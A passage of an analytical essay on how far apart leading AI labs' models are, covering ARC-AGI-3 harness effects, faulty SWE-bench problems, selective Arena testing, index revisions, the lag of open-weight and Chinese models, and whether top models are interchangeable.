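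Six weeks after Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 32 points higher. This is the most informative comparison because both scores are well away from the ends of the scale and both models used the same harness. But ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at its "high" effort setting, while Astra's 62.7% came at "max". At "high", Astra scored 54.8%, a lead of about 25 points, though the two labs may not mean the same thing by "high". Opus 5 does seem to have been the right Anthropic model to compare, since The Decoder reports that ARC Prize put the company's Fable-class models at only around 20%.

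The July and September gaps were both large in points but short-lived. OpenAI passed Opus 5's score 41 days after ARC Prize published it, so it took at most six weeks to make up a 22-point deficit. When scores on a test rise this quickly, the gap between two labs depends largely on which released a model last.

ARC Prize also published a second result for Astra on 3 September. The Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction, took it to 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for every effort setting:

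| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The test is saturated when the models use the adapter. The settings then span only about three points, compared with 45 with the standard harness. Converting the scores back into logits doesn't make the settings easier to compare, because near the top of a test a little luck can produce a large difference in estimated ability. By that method, "high" would beat "max" by 2.7 logits, about twice the gap between Opus 5 and Astra on the standard harness.

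Other companies say they have also brought Opus 5 close to a perfect score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that let the model search its own game logs and write scripts. It reports that the model completed every level of 25 games, though this is the vendor's own result. If it is right, two models that are 32 points apart with minimal software score almost the same when each has good software. But a harness can also contain the solution. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness, the model scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, therefore rules out software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

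The standard harness is the better guide to the gap between labs because only the model varies, though it handicaps a model whose developer trained it to rely on its earlier reasoning. Only one comparison is plainly wrong, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and it spread the most widely. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which acknowledges that TNW had also printed the comparison, explains that those scores come from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

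### Faulty questions and moving scores

A test can also stop separating models while their scores are still well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real bugs to fix in published software and runs automatic checks on each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models' training data had included some of the benchmark's problems, and concluded that the test was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

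The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the top five models on the test were within 1.3 percentage points of each other in March, a difference of six or seven problems. More than ten times as many problems were faulty, so the order of the five models means very little.

Memorization may matter most on these problems. If a check accepts only the original programmers' solution, a model that has memorized it has an advantage over one that produces a different correct solution. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% in April, so it failed 62 problems and must have passed at least 20 of the faulty ones. It may have produced the expected solutions without having memorized them, but we can't tell from the score. All the labs train on much the same public code, so leaked answers could easily make their scores more similar.

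Even the published numbers can change. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed. One was a competitor's score. Claude Fable 5.1's result on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the harness and the particular run. If so, that variation is often as large as the gap between the top labs.

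### Choosing what to show on the Arena

The Arena has no answer key, so its questions can't be faulty in the same way, and a model can't reach 100% by memorising the answers. But selective publication can distort its rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that some labs had tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. It also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, which helps a lab learn what voters like.

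Picking the best of many results raises the score even when all the versions are equally good. If each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), the highest of 27 ratings would on average be about 20 points too high. The top four labs' ratings spanned only 22 points in March 2026.

LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness, replying that any developer may submit several versions and that one purpose of the testing is to help developers find the version people prefer. It also keeps collecting votes on a model after its release, which should gradually remove the part of a rating that was luck. This answers the statistical objection well, at least for models with many new votes. It doesn't answer the other objection, that a lab with more attempts can fit its model more closely to voters' tastes without making it more capable.

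In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on the Arena for Llama 4 Maverick, but it had earned that rank with an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. For a few days, the Arena wrongly showed Meta almost level with the leader. The version people could download ranked far lower once LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its own rules. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the Llama 4 results, according to TNW.

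### When the index changes

Combined indexes don't depend on any one test, but their owners have to replace tests as models master them, which can immediately change the measured gap between two labs. When Astra came out in September 2026, it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. TNW reported that this was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The next day, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of the index, which had harder tasks and more private questions. Version 4.3 followed soon after, and Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on it.

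On the newer version of the index, Astra scored eight points lower and Fable 5.1 thirteen points lower, which erased Anthropic's lead even though neither model's ability had changed. The newer version may well be the better measure, since private questions are harder to leak. But anyone who plotted the results from both versions as one line would see OpenAI catch up within a week. Comparing scores over a longer period can mislead in the same way. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, but the tests had changed in between, so the similar scores don't show that five months passed without progress.

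### Two proposals for telling models apart

Amin proposes replacing a test when the spread of the top five models' scores on it is less than 0.2 times their spread on a possible replacement. In early 2026, the five best models on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, were 1.3 points apart on that test and 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The ratio is 0.14, so under this rule GPQA Diamond should replace SWE-bench Verified. The spread on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions, was 26.4 points. GPQA Diamond's ratio to that test is 0.34, so it can stay in use for now.

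In Amin's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.5, from a Chinese developer, scored 80.6% and 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified but 94.3% and 85.2% on GPQA Diamond. Near the top of the scale, that nine-point gap is about one logit, as large as the gap between 50% and 73%.

However, the rule is seriously flawed because it picks the five models by their coding scores, which guarantees that those scores are close together. If the five were picked by their GPQA scores instead, MiniMax M2.5 would drop out and the spread on GPQA would shrink. A low ratio is also only a reason to check a test, not proof that the test has failed, because the labs may really be equal at coding. And because developers reported most of the scores themselves, some of the spread may come from differences in how they ran the tests.

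OpenAI wants to avoid questions and answers altogether. Jakub Pachocki published his chart of the company's losses in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he also proposed comparing labs by the loss of their models on text they have never seen. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each actual next token)

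Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Pachocki says a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1, assuming natural logarithms. At that level, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between about two equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki expects loss to stay informative as benchmarks are replaced. He notes that the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4.

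Loss has a limit too, because text contains some randomness that no model can predict, but nobody knows where that limit is. Pachocki concedes that as models approach it, ever smaller improvements in loss will represent larger gains in intelligence. This is another form of saturation. He also concedes that loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about.

Loss leaves out the gains from reasoning, which are large. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The two models would look nearly equal if compared by loss alone, but almost every other measure finds a huge gap between them. On the ECI, OpenAI's models gained more than 20 points in that time.

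Comparing labs is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. If one lab's tokens average 4 bytes and its model's loss is 0.80 per token, while another's average 3.2 bytes and its model's loss is 0.70, the first model predicts better despite its higher loss. It needs 0.29 bits per byte of text, and the second needs 0.32. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested bits per byte as the common unit for this reason. Labs would also need to test on the same text. OpenAI used its own internal code, which could favour models trained on similar code. Google DeepMind researchers say in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

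The only direct comparison so far is between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft has access to OpenAI's test text and uses the same tokens, and thezvi quotes Suleyman's figure of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to the figure for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This puts Microsoft a few months behind OpenAI in this part of training. The comparison does not cover the finished models, which depend heavily on later training. Anthropic and Google had not published comparable figures when thezvi called on them to do so.

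### Which claims of convergence survive

The broad claim that the leading labs are closer in general ability than they were in 2023 survives these objections. The 205-point gap between OpenAI and Google on the Arena in early 2023 was far larger than selective testing could plausibly create or remove. A stronger objection is that easy questions bring the ratings closer together, because voters can't choose between two good answers. But the ECI is designed to account for easy tests, and the labs have moved closer on it too. It can still detect a large gap, as it did with Meta at the end of 2025.

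Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores are too close for the ECI to rank the two labs, and a new version of the Intelligence Index was enough to erase a five-point lead. These results are a reason to doubt any announced winner, but they aren't evidence that the labs' models have the same ability. On ARC-AGI-3, there were gaps of 22 and 32 points between the two labs within six weeks, in opposite directions.

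Claims that rest on one test where nearly every model scores at the top or bottom should be dropped unless a harder or easier test supports them. This applies to claims about general ability based on the near tie on MMLU at the end of 2024. It also applies to claims based on the near tie on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, or on any future tie at 99% on ARC-AGI-3's games.

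## How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best Chinese models of spring and summer 2026 were about five months behind the American frontier when they came out. Other measures from the same months range from no lag to ten months. By late November the gap was probably wider, but the evidence for that is thinner.

### Two comparisons that overlap

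People often conflate the gap between open-weight and closed models with the gap between China and the United States, because the strongest open-weight models now come from China. According to Counterpoint Research, only two open-weight models scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The best open-weight model from outside China, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 38.

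The overlap is recent. In Stanford HAI's record of the Arena, the leading open-weight models of 2023 and 2024 were American or French, and a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, took over only in 2025. When the open-weight gap nearly vanished in August 2024, the model responsible was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, so that result says nothing about China. These are the gaps at the dates Stanford HAI singles out, with the win rates they imply:

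| Date | Comparison | Best follower | Gap in Arena points | Expected win rate of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Closed over open | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Closed over open | Llama 3.1-405B | 7 | 51% |
| February 2025 | US over China | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | US over China | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | 39 | 56% |
| March 2026 | Closed over open | GLM-5 | 49 | 57% |

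The open-weight and Chinese gaps both reopened after a near tie. In March 2026 the open-weight gap was the larger one, because the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, was closed and rated ten points above GLM-5, the best open-weight model.

Some Chinese models are also closed at first and open later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks. Until its weights are released, such a model counts as Chinese but not as open-weight.

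Open-weight models have had a shorter lag on the ECI than Chinese models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found for 2023 to October 2025. For Chinese models, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

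Part of the difference is due to Meta, whose Llama 3.1-405B was almost level with the leader in July 2024, two months after DeepSeek-V2 came out nearly 14 months behind. Some of the rest is probably due to different counting rules. Epoch's four-month figure includes an allowance for measurement error and would be six months without it, while the 14-month maximum for China matches DeepSeek-V2's lag with no such allowance.

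The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are losing ground. The newer average covers only five months, so a single release can change it a lot.

### One model, many lags

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open-weight model, and some people took it as proof that China had caught up. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind.

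Kimi K3 did lead on some tests. On the Arena's ranking for front-end code, the part of a website that users see, it had 1,679 points and Claude Fable 5 had 1,631, which implies that voters would prefer Kimi K3 to Fable 5 57% of the time. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks and that none was a serious test of mathematics. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

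scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag in several ways:

| Index | Method | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Nearest American models above and below | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis | Fitted trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI | Nearest American models above and below | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI | Fitted trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI | Forecast of when China matches Claude Mythos Preview | 11 |

On the ECI, the nearest American models were GPT-5.3 Codex, from early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March. This gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, a range that accounts for the spacing of releases but not for error in the score. Kimi K3's ECI of 155.5 was scaling01's own preliminary estimate, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's late-May scores, the top of that interval would put Kimi K3 between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, with a lag of about three to four months. The bottom would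 put it between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, with a lag of seven to eight months. Kimi K3's lag is therefore roughly three to eight months, with five the best guess.

Trend lines reduce the effect of release timing, and scaling01 prefers them. They give Kimi K3 a longer lag on both indices because it was better than expected from the earlier Chinese models. The trend line understates China's position if Kimi K3 was the start of faster progress, but it is the better guide if Kimi K3 was just an unusually good release.

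The results depend more on the choice of index than on the method. If these trends continued, China would overtake the United States on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would never overtake it on the ECI.

The eleven-month forecast also depends on whose trend one extends. scaling01 gets 8.6 months using Moonshot's own trend instead of China's as a whole, and 8.8 months using Z.ai's, which would mean matching Mythos Preview in late December 2026. Elon Musk made a similar guess in June, saying that China would match the frontier of that time by early 2027. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, replied that it wouldn't take that long.

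### Benchmarks chosen by era

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of one continuous trend and divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era, they choose about four benchmarks that mattered at the time, set the best result on each to 100, and average the results. They then measure how long an open-weight model took to match an early closed model of that era.

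In the reasoning era, DeepSeek matched OpenAI's September 2024 o1-preview after 8.5 months, with an updated R1 in May 2025. The original R1 was within five Arena points of the American leader but 12 points short on this composite. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

These forward-looking lags are unusually valuable because they are measured after the fact, so they show how long a closed model's lead over open-weight models actually lasted. But they cover only the tasks that benchmarks of the time tested, and they can't be measured for a closed model that no open-weight model has matched yet.

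Cloutier and colleagues go further and say that the catching-up time halves with each era, but the evidence for this is poor. There are only three eras, and the result depends on the starting model. For the first era they use GPT-3.5 Turbo, which open-weight models passed in July 2024, about 17 months after its release. If we start from GPT-4o instead, which DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched, the lag is a little over seven months in the first era and rises to 8.5 months in the second. It falls in the third, but only to six months if we use GPT-5.2, which is well short of halving.

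Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the agent-era composite, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their own daily work. They attribute this discrepancy partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to how easily a developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark.

### Private tests and cyberattacks

Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a longer lag on tests whose questions are secret, as would be expected if developers train towards public benchmarks. His estimates from before GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, reported in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, were four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. He thinks Chinese labs may be teaching to the test without meaning to. They would not be the only ones, since Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says many labs commonly buy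 training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) places it clearly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. These are some of its results:

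| Test | Published? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser) | Yes | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

At least part of the contrast between the first two rows comes from how hard the tests are, so whether a test is secret can't explain all of it. GPQA Diamond is nearly saturated and PortBench isn't, and GLM-5.2 is also far behind on ExploitBench, which is public. CAISI combines the results of all its tests by a method much like the ECI's, and on that basis it judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

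CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on cyber skills alone, where it performed about as well as Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached the same result on 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI also ran longer tests, in which a model must attack a simulated network from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

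AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall on them because it can't keep to a plan, even though it has the cyber skills for the next step. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, and it doesn't expect its result to predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

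The next two open-weight leaders, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, give mixed evidence. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the best American models, which averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. Z.ai then reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. If the two figures are comparable, an open-weight developer had made up most of April's jump on this test by August. Z.ai also put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on CyberGym, at 84.5% to 83.8%, but Mythos 5 led by 24 points on ExploitBench.

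Epoch's cyber index is less favourable to GLM-5.3. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the model scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. The news site Tom's Hardware later described this as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. That is wrong because Barry measured only cyber skills and compared GLM-5.3 with the past frontier, not with one current model.

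Cyber scores may soon become a worse guide to general ability, because a low score may reflect a developer's choice to limit cyber skills rather than the limits of what it could build. Moonshot says it removed cyber material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to avoid releasing a dangerous open-weight model. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without this precaution.

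### A forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the lag between open-weight and closed models. For each month he took the best open-weight score on the Artificial Analysis index and looked up when closed models had first reached it. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line fitted to it reached zero on 3 December 2026.

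Dborin (2026) doubted the prediction in his title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. When he repeated the analysis with 18 of the scores that Artificial Analysis publishes, the average lag of open models was almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other tests it had grown moderately.

Differences in what the measures test help explain some of the conflicting results. Open-weight developers gained most in coding and agent work, which dominates both the Artificial Analysis index and the newest SemiAnalysis composite. They have caught up much less on measures with more mathematics and science, such as the ECI.

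The flat average has its own problems, though. Four of the 18 scores are combined indices, so Dborin counted some tests twice. Several others, such as MATH 500 and two sets of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, are old enough to be nearly saturated. If the leader once scored 99% on such a test and the follower is stuck at 98%, the recorded lag grows by a month every month, even though the two hardly differ in ability. This may explain some of the growth in the lag that Dborin found outside coding.

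The forecast of no lag looked good for only a few weeks. In mid-July, Kimi K3 was three points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, with a lag of about a month and a half. By late November, days before the forecast date, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it also lists as the leading open-weight model.

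Artificial Analysis had revised the index in the meantime, and Tom's Hardware says the added tests, including one of how often a model invents facts, put Chinese models slightly further behind. The revisions probably account for only a small part of the change, because they left the gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 at 12 points. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in July, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2* gives it 39 on version 4.3. Claude Opus 5 went from 63 to 51 over the same revisions.

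The gap seems to have widened mostly because of new closed models. If the scores are comparable, 14 of the gap's 18 points separate Anthropic's Opus 5, released in July, from its Fable 5.2, released in November. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after Opus 5, and it still scored four points lower. The lag was therefore at least four months by 3 December, and the flat average was the better forecast of it.

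### How far behind in November?

Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro had suggested a smaller gap. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the command-line test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes that nobody had independently checked these results at launch. It also describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so a big rise in general ability would have been surprising. The near tie may well be real for command-line tasks, and it is compatible with a large gap on a broader index.

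Tom's Hardware estimates in a headline that Chinese models may fall behind "by up to nine months". It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, then assumes that tighter limits on distillation will slow Chinese labs further, on top of their trouble getting chips. It doesn't show how it calculated the nine-month figure.

Nine months is still a reasonable upper estimate of the lag on the ECI. American models reached Kimi K3's estimated score in early February 2026, so by late November that level was a little over nine months old. The lag would be that long only if no Chinese model since July had improved on Kimi K3. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro did, by about five percentage points on the company's own test of long coding tasks. The lag is therefore probably between four and nine months, with the lower figure implied by the Artificial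 Analysis scores. An independent ECI score for Kimi K3.1 Pro would narrow that range considerably.

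## Are the leading models interchangeable in practice?

Two models are interchangeable for a customer if either would do the job about equally well, so the customer buys the cheaper one. Models with the same overall score may not be interchangeable, because one may be better at mathematics and the other at summarising contracts, and a company that only wants contracts summarised would prefer the second. If the leading models were interchangeable, they would have similar strengths and weaknesses, and a small difference in price would move a lot of business from one lab to another.

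### Different winners on different tests

In the launch comparisons of autumn 2026, Anthropic led on programming, Google on business workflows and OpenAI on multi-step professional work.

Different labs winning different tests is weak evidence that their models have different strengths. If three labs had identical models and luck decided every test, the same lab would win three tests in a row only one time in nine. The size of the gaps is better evidence. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 12.5 points on the workflow test, more than the few points that OpenAI considers normal variation in such scores.

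A real difference between labs should also reappear in one release after another. Amin looked for this in 34 models from ten labs, released between June 2024 and March 2026. He compared their scores on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, and GPQA Diamond, the science test. Models that do well on one usually do well on the other, and the line that best fits the scores is

expected GPQA score = 46.4 + 0.513 × SWE-bench score

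A model above the line is better at science than its coding score would suggest. Google's models were on average 5.5 points above it and Anthropic's were 6.9 points below, which fits Anthropic's reputation for coding. But two Anthropic models differed by more than the two labs' averages did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the line and Claude Opus 4.6 was about 3.4 points above it. GPT-5.4 moved 7.8 points towards science when it used more computing power per answer, so a customer can considerably change a model's balance between science and coding by changing its effort setting. The developers reported most of these scores themselves, and many of the SWE-bench problems were faulty, so small distances from the line mean little.

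### Profiles on the Arena

The Arena has a longer record, based on votes instead of self-reported scores. Naveen Raman, Fei Fang and Yiling Chen analysed it in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The Arena also rates models separately by category, and the study uses eight of these categories: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, long queries, multi-turn conversations and questions in English.

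To isolate a lab's profile, the study has to remove two things from each rating: how good the lab is overall, and how high ratings in that category tend to be. Suppose there were just two labs and two categories, with these invented ratings:

| | Coding | Creative writing | Lab's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 1,500 | 1,460 | 1,480 |
| Lab B | 1,440 | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Category's average | 1,470 | 1,450 | 1,460 |

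Lab A's overall rating is 20 points above average, and coding ratings are 10 points above average, so we would expect A to score 1,490 in coding. It scores 1,500, which makes coding a relative strength of 10 points. By the same calculation, A has a relative weakness of 10 points in writing. Lab B is relatively strong in writing and relatively weak in coding, although A is better at both.

Raman, Fang and Chen found some lasting strengths and weaknesses of this kind. In 29 of 104 combinations of a developer and a category, the developer was either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Anthropic, for example, was always relatively weak on questions in English, and the Canadian developer Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing. If a developer had five top models in succession, each equally likely to be relatively strong or weak in a category,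 all five would match one time in 16, so chance would produce only six or seven such combinations. The other 75 combinations switched between strong and weak at least once, so most strengths and weaknesses did not last.

The study also found that some developers' models had similar strengths and weaknesses. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and multi-turn conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong in instruction following and long queries. On this evidence, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are closer substitutes for each other than for Google's.

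Across all pairs of developers, the average similarity of profiles was −0.048, compared with −0.051 when the study shuffled capabilities among developers at random. The method gives an average close to this almost regardless of the developers' profiles, so the result does little to support the study's interpretation that there is no common profile. The method measures each developer against the average developer, so the strengths and weaknesses in each category cancel out. With 20 equally specialised developers, the average similarity would be −0.053 no matter who was good at what. It would be the same if their profiles were almost identical, because the calculation would compare only the small differences that remained.

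The size of the differences is a better guide. Raman, Fang and Chen found that the differences grew at first and then shrank, so labs' profiles have become more alike in the recent data, although some differences persist.

New models also tend to improve more in categories where a lab was further behind. The study measured each developer's gap to its best rival in each category just before it replaced its top model, and how much the replacement improved on the old model in that category. Across 106 replacements by 12 developers, a gap that was 10 points larger predicted 4.8 points more improvement. Some of this effect could be false, because unlucky votes that made the old model look worse than it was would inflate both the gap and the improvement. To estimate the false effect, the study split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models on each half. It was about one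 point for every 10 points of gap, a fifth of the effect the study had found.

Labs can catch up where they are behind and still keep some of their weaknesses. The calculation compares each gap with the same lab's usual gap in that category, so it shows that unusually large gaps tend to shrink. It doesn't show whether the usual gap shrinks too.

Competition may have little to do with this catching up. When the study separated the old model's rating from its strongest rival's, only the old model's rating helped predict how good the new model would be. A lab that fixed its own worst faults without looking at other labs' models would produce the same pattern.

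The field has also become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the Arena's top model and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. Some of this may be because the Arena added models, since 50th place is a better result among 400 models than among 100. The number of developers near the top matters more to customers, and the number with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

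### How labs can chase the same ranking and still differ

Raman, Fang and Chen constructed a mathematical game to find out when labs that all want to win on the same ranking would build the same model. Each lab divides its investment among several capabilities. A production function, which can differ from lab to lab, determines how much capability a given investment produces. A lab's payoff is its average win rate against the others, minus the cost of its investment. The labs are in equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing only its own investments.

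If the labs all have the same production function, with returns that diminish fast enough, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical models. But labs that are good at different things can end up specialising. The paper's example has two labs and two capabilities, say coding and writing, which count equally. Lab A gets four times as much capability from its first investment in coding as from the same investment in writing, and the reverse is true for Lab B. In equilibrium, each lab invests one unit in its stronger field and nothing in the other. Each then wins two thirds of the contests in its stronger field and one third in the other.

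Lab A loses most writing contests, but it still has no reason to invest in writing. At the equilibrium, a little more investment in coding raises its win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost of the investment. Investment in writing would raise it by only 1/36 per unit. A has not yet used up the easy gains in writing, which doubles the return relative to coding, but it is only a quarter as productive in writing, so the net return is half as large. If A were more than half as productive in writing as in coding, it would gain from investing in both.

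The paper also has an example with the opposite result. Two labs with very different production functions end up with almost identical profiles, because one capability counts for 65% of the score and each lab finds its own way to build it. So the game can lead to either specialisation or sameness, depending on the labs' real production functions, which outsiders don't know.

Raman, Fang and Chen do not claim that rankings caused the patterns they found on the Arena. They also acknowledge that differences between profiles on the Arena may not matter much for people's work.

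### Use is spreading out, but revenue is concentrated

The same study measured which models people use, with daily data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of models through one service. Switching is unusually easy there. From January 2025 to August 2026, the effective number of model developers on OpenRouter rose 2.7-fold. This number is the inverse of the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration:

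effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared market shares)

If four developers have 25% of the market each, their squared shares sum to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and the effective number is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the sum is 0.52 and the effective number is 1.9, so the market is about as concentrated as one with two equal developers.

Users don't insist on the best model. Models within 150 Arena points of the leader accounted for 70% of OpenRouter's tokens, but a model 150 points behind would lose about 70% of head-to-head comparisons with the leader.

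Much of the new variety seems to come from cheaper models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study in which closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American labs had 23%, although their total use was still growing. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes closed models from every developer. The 80% is also uncertain, because *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) cites another 2025 estimate, by Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, in which open-weight models had about 48% of tokens. But even if closed models started with only half of the tokens, a fall to 23% for the four main labs would suggest that a lot of use has moved elsewhere.

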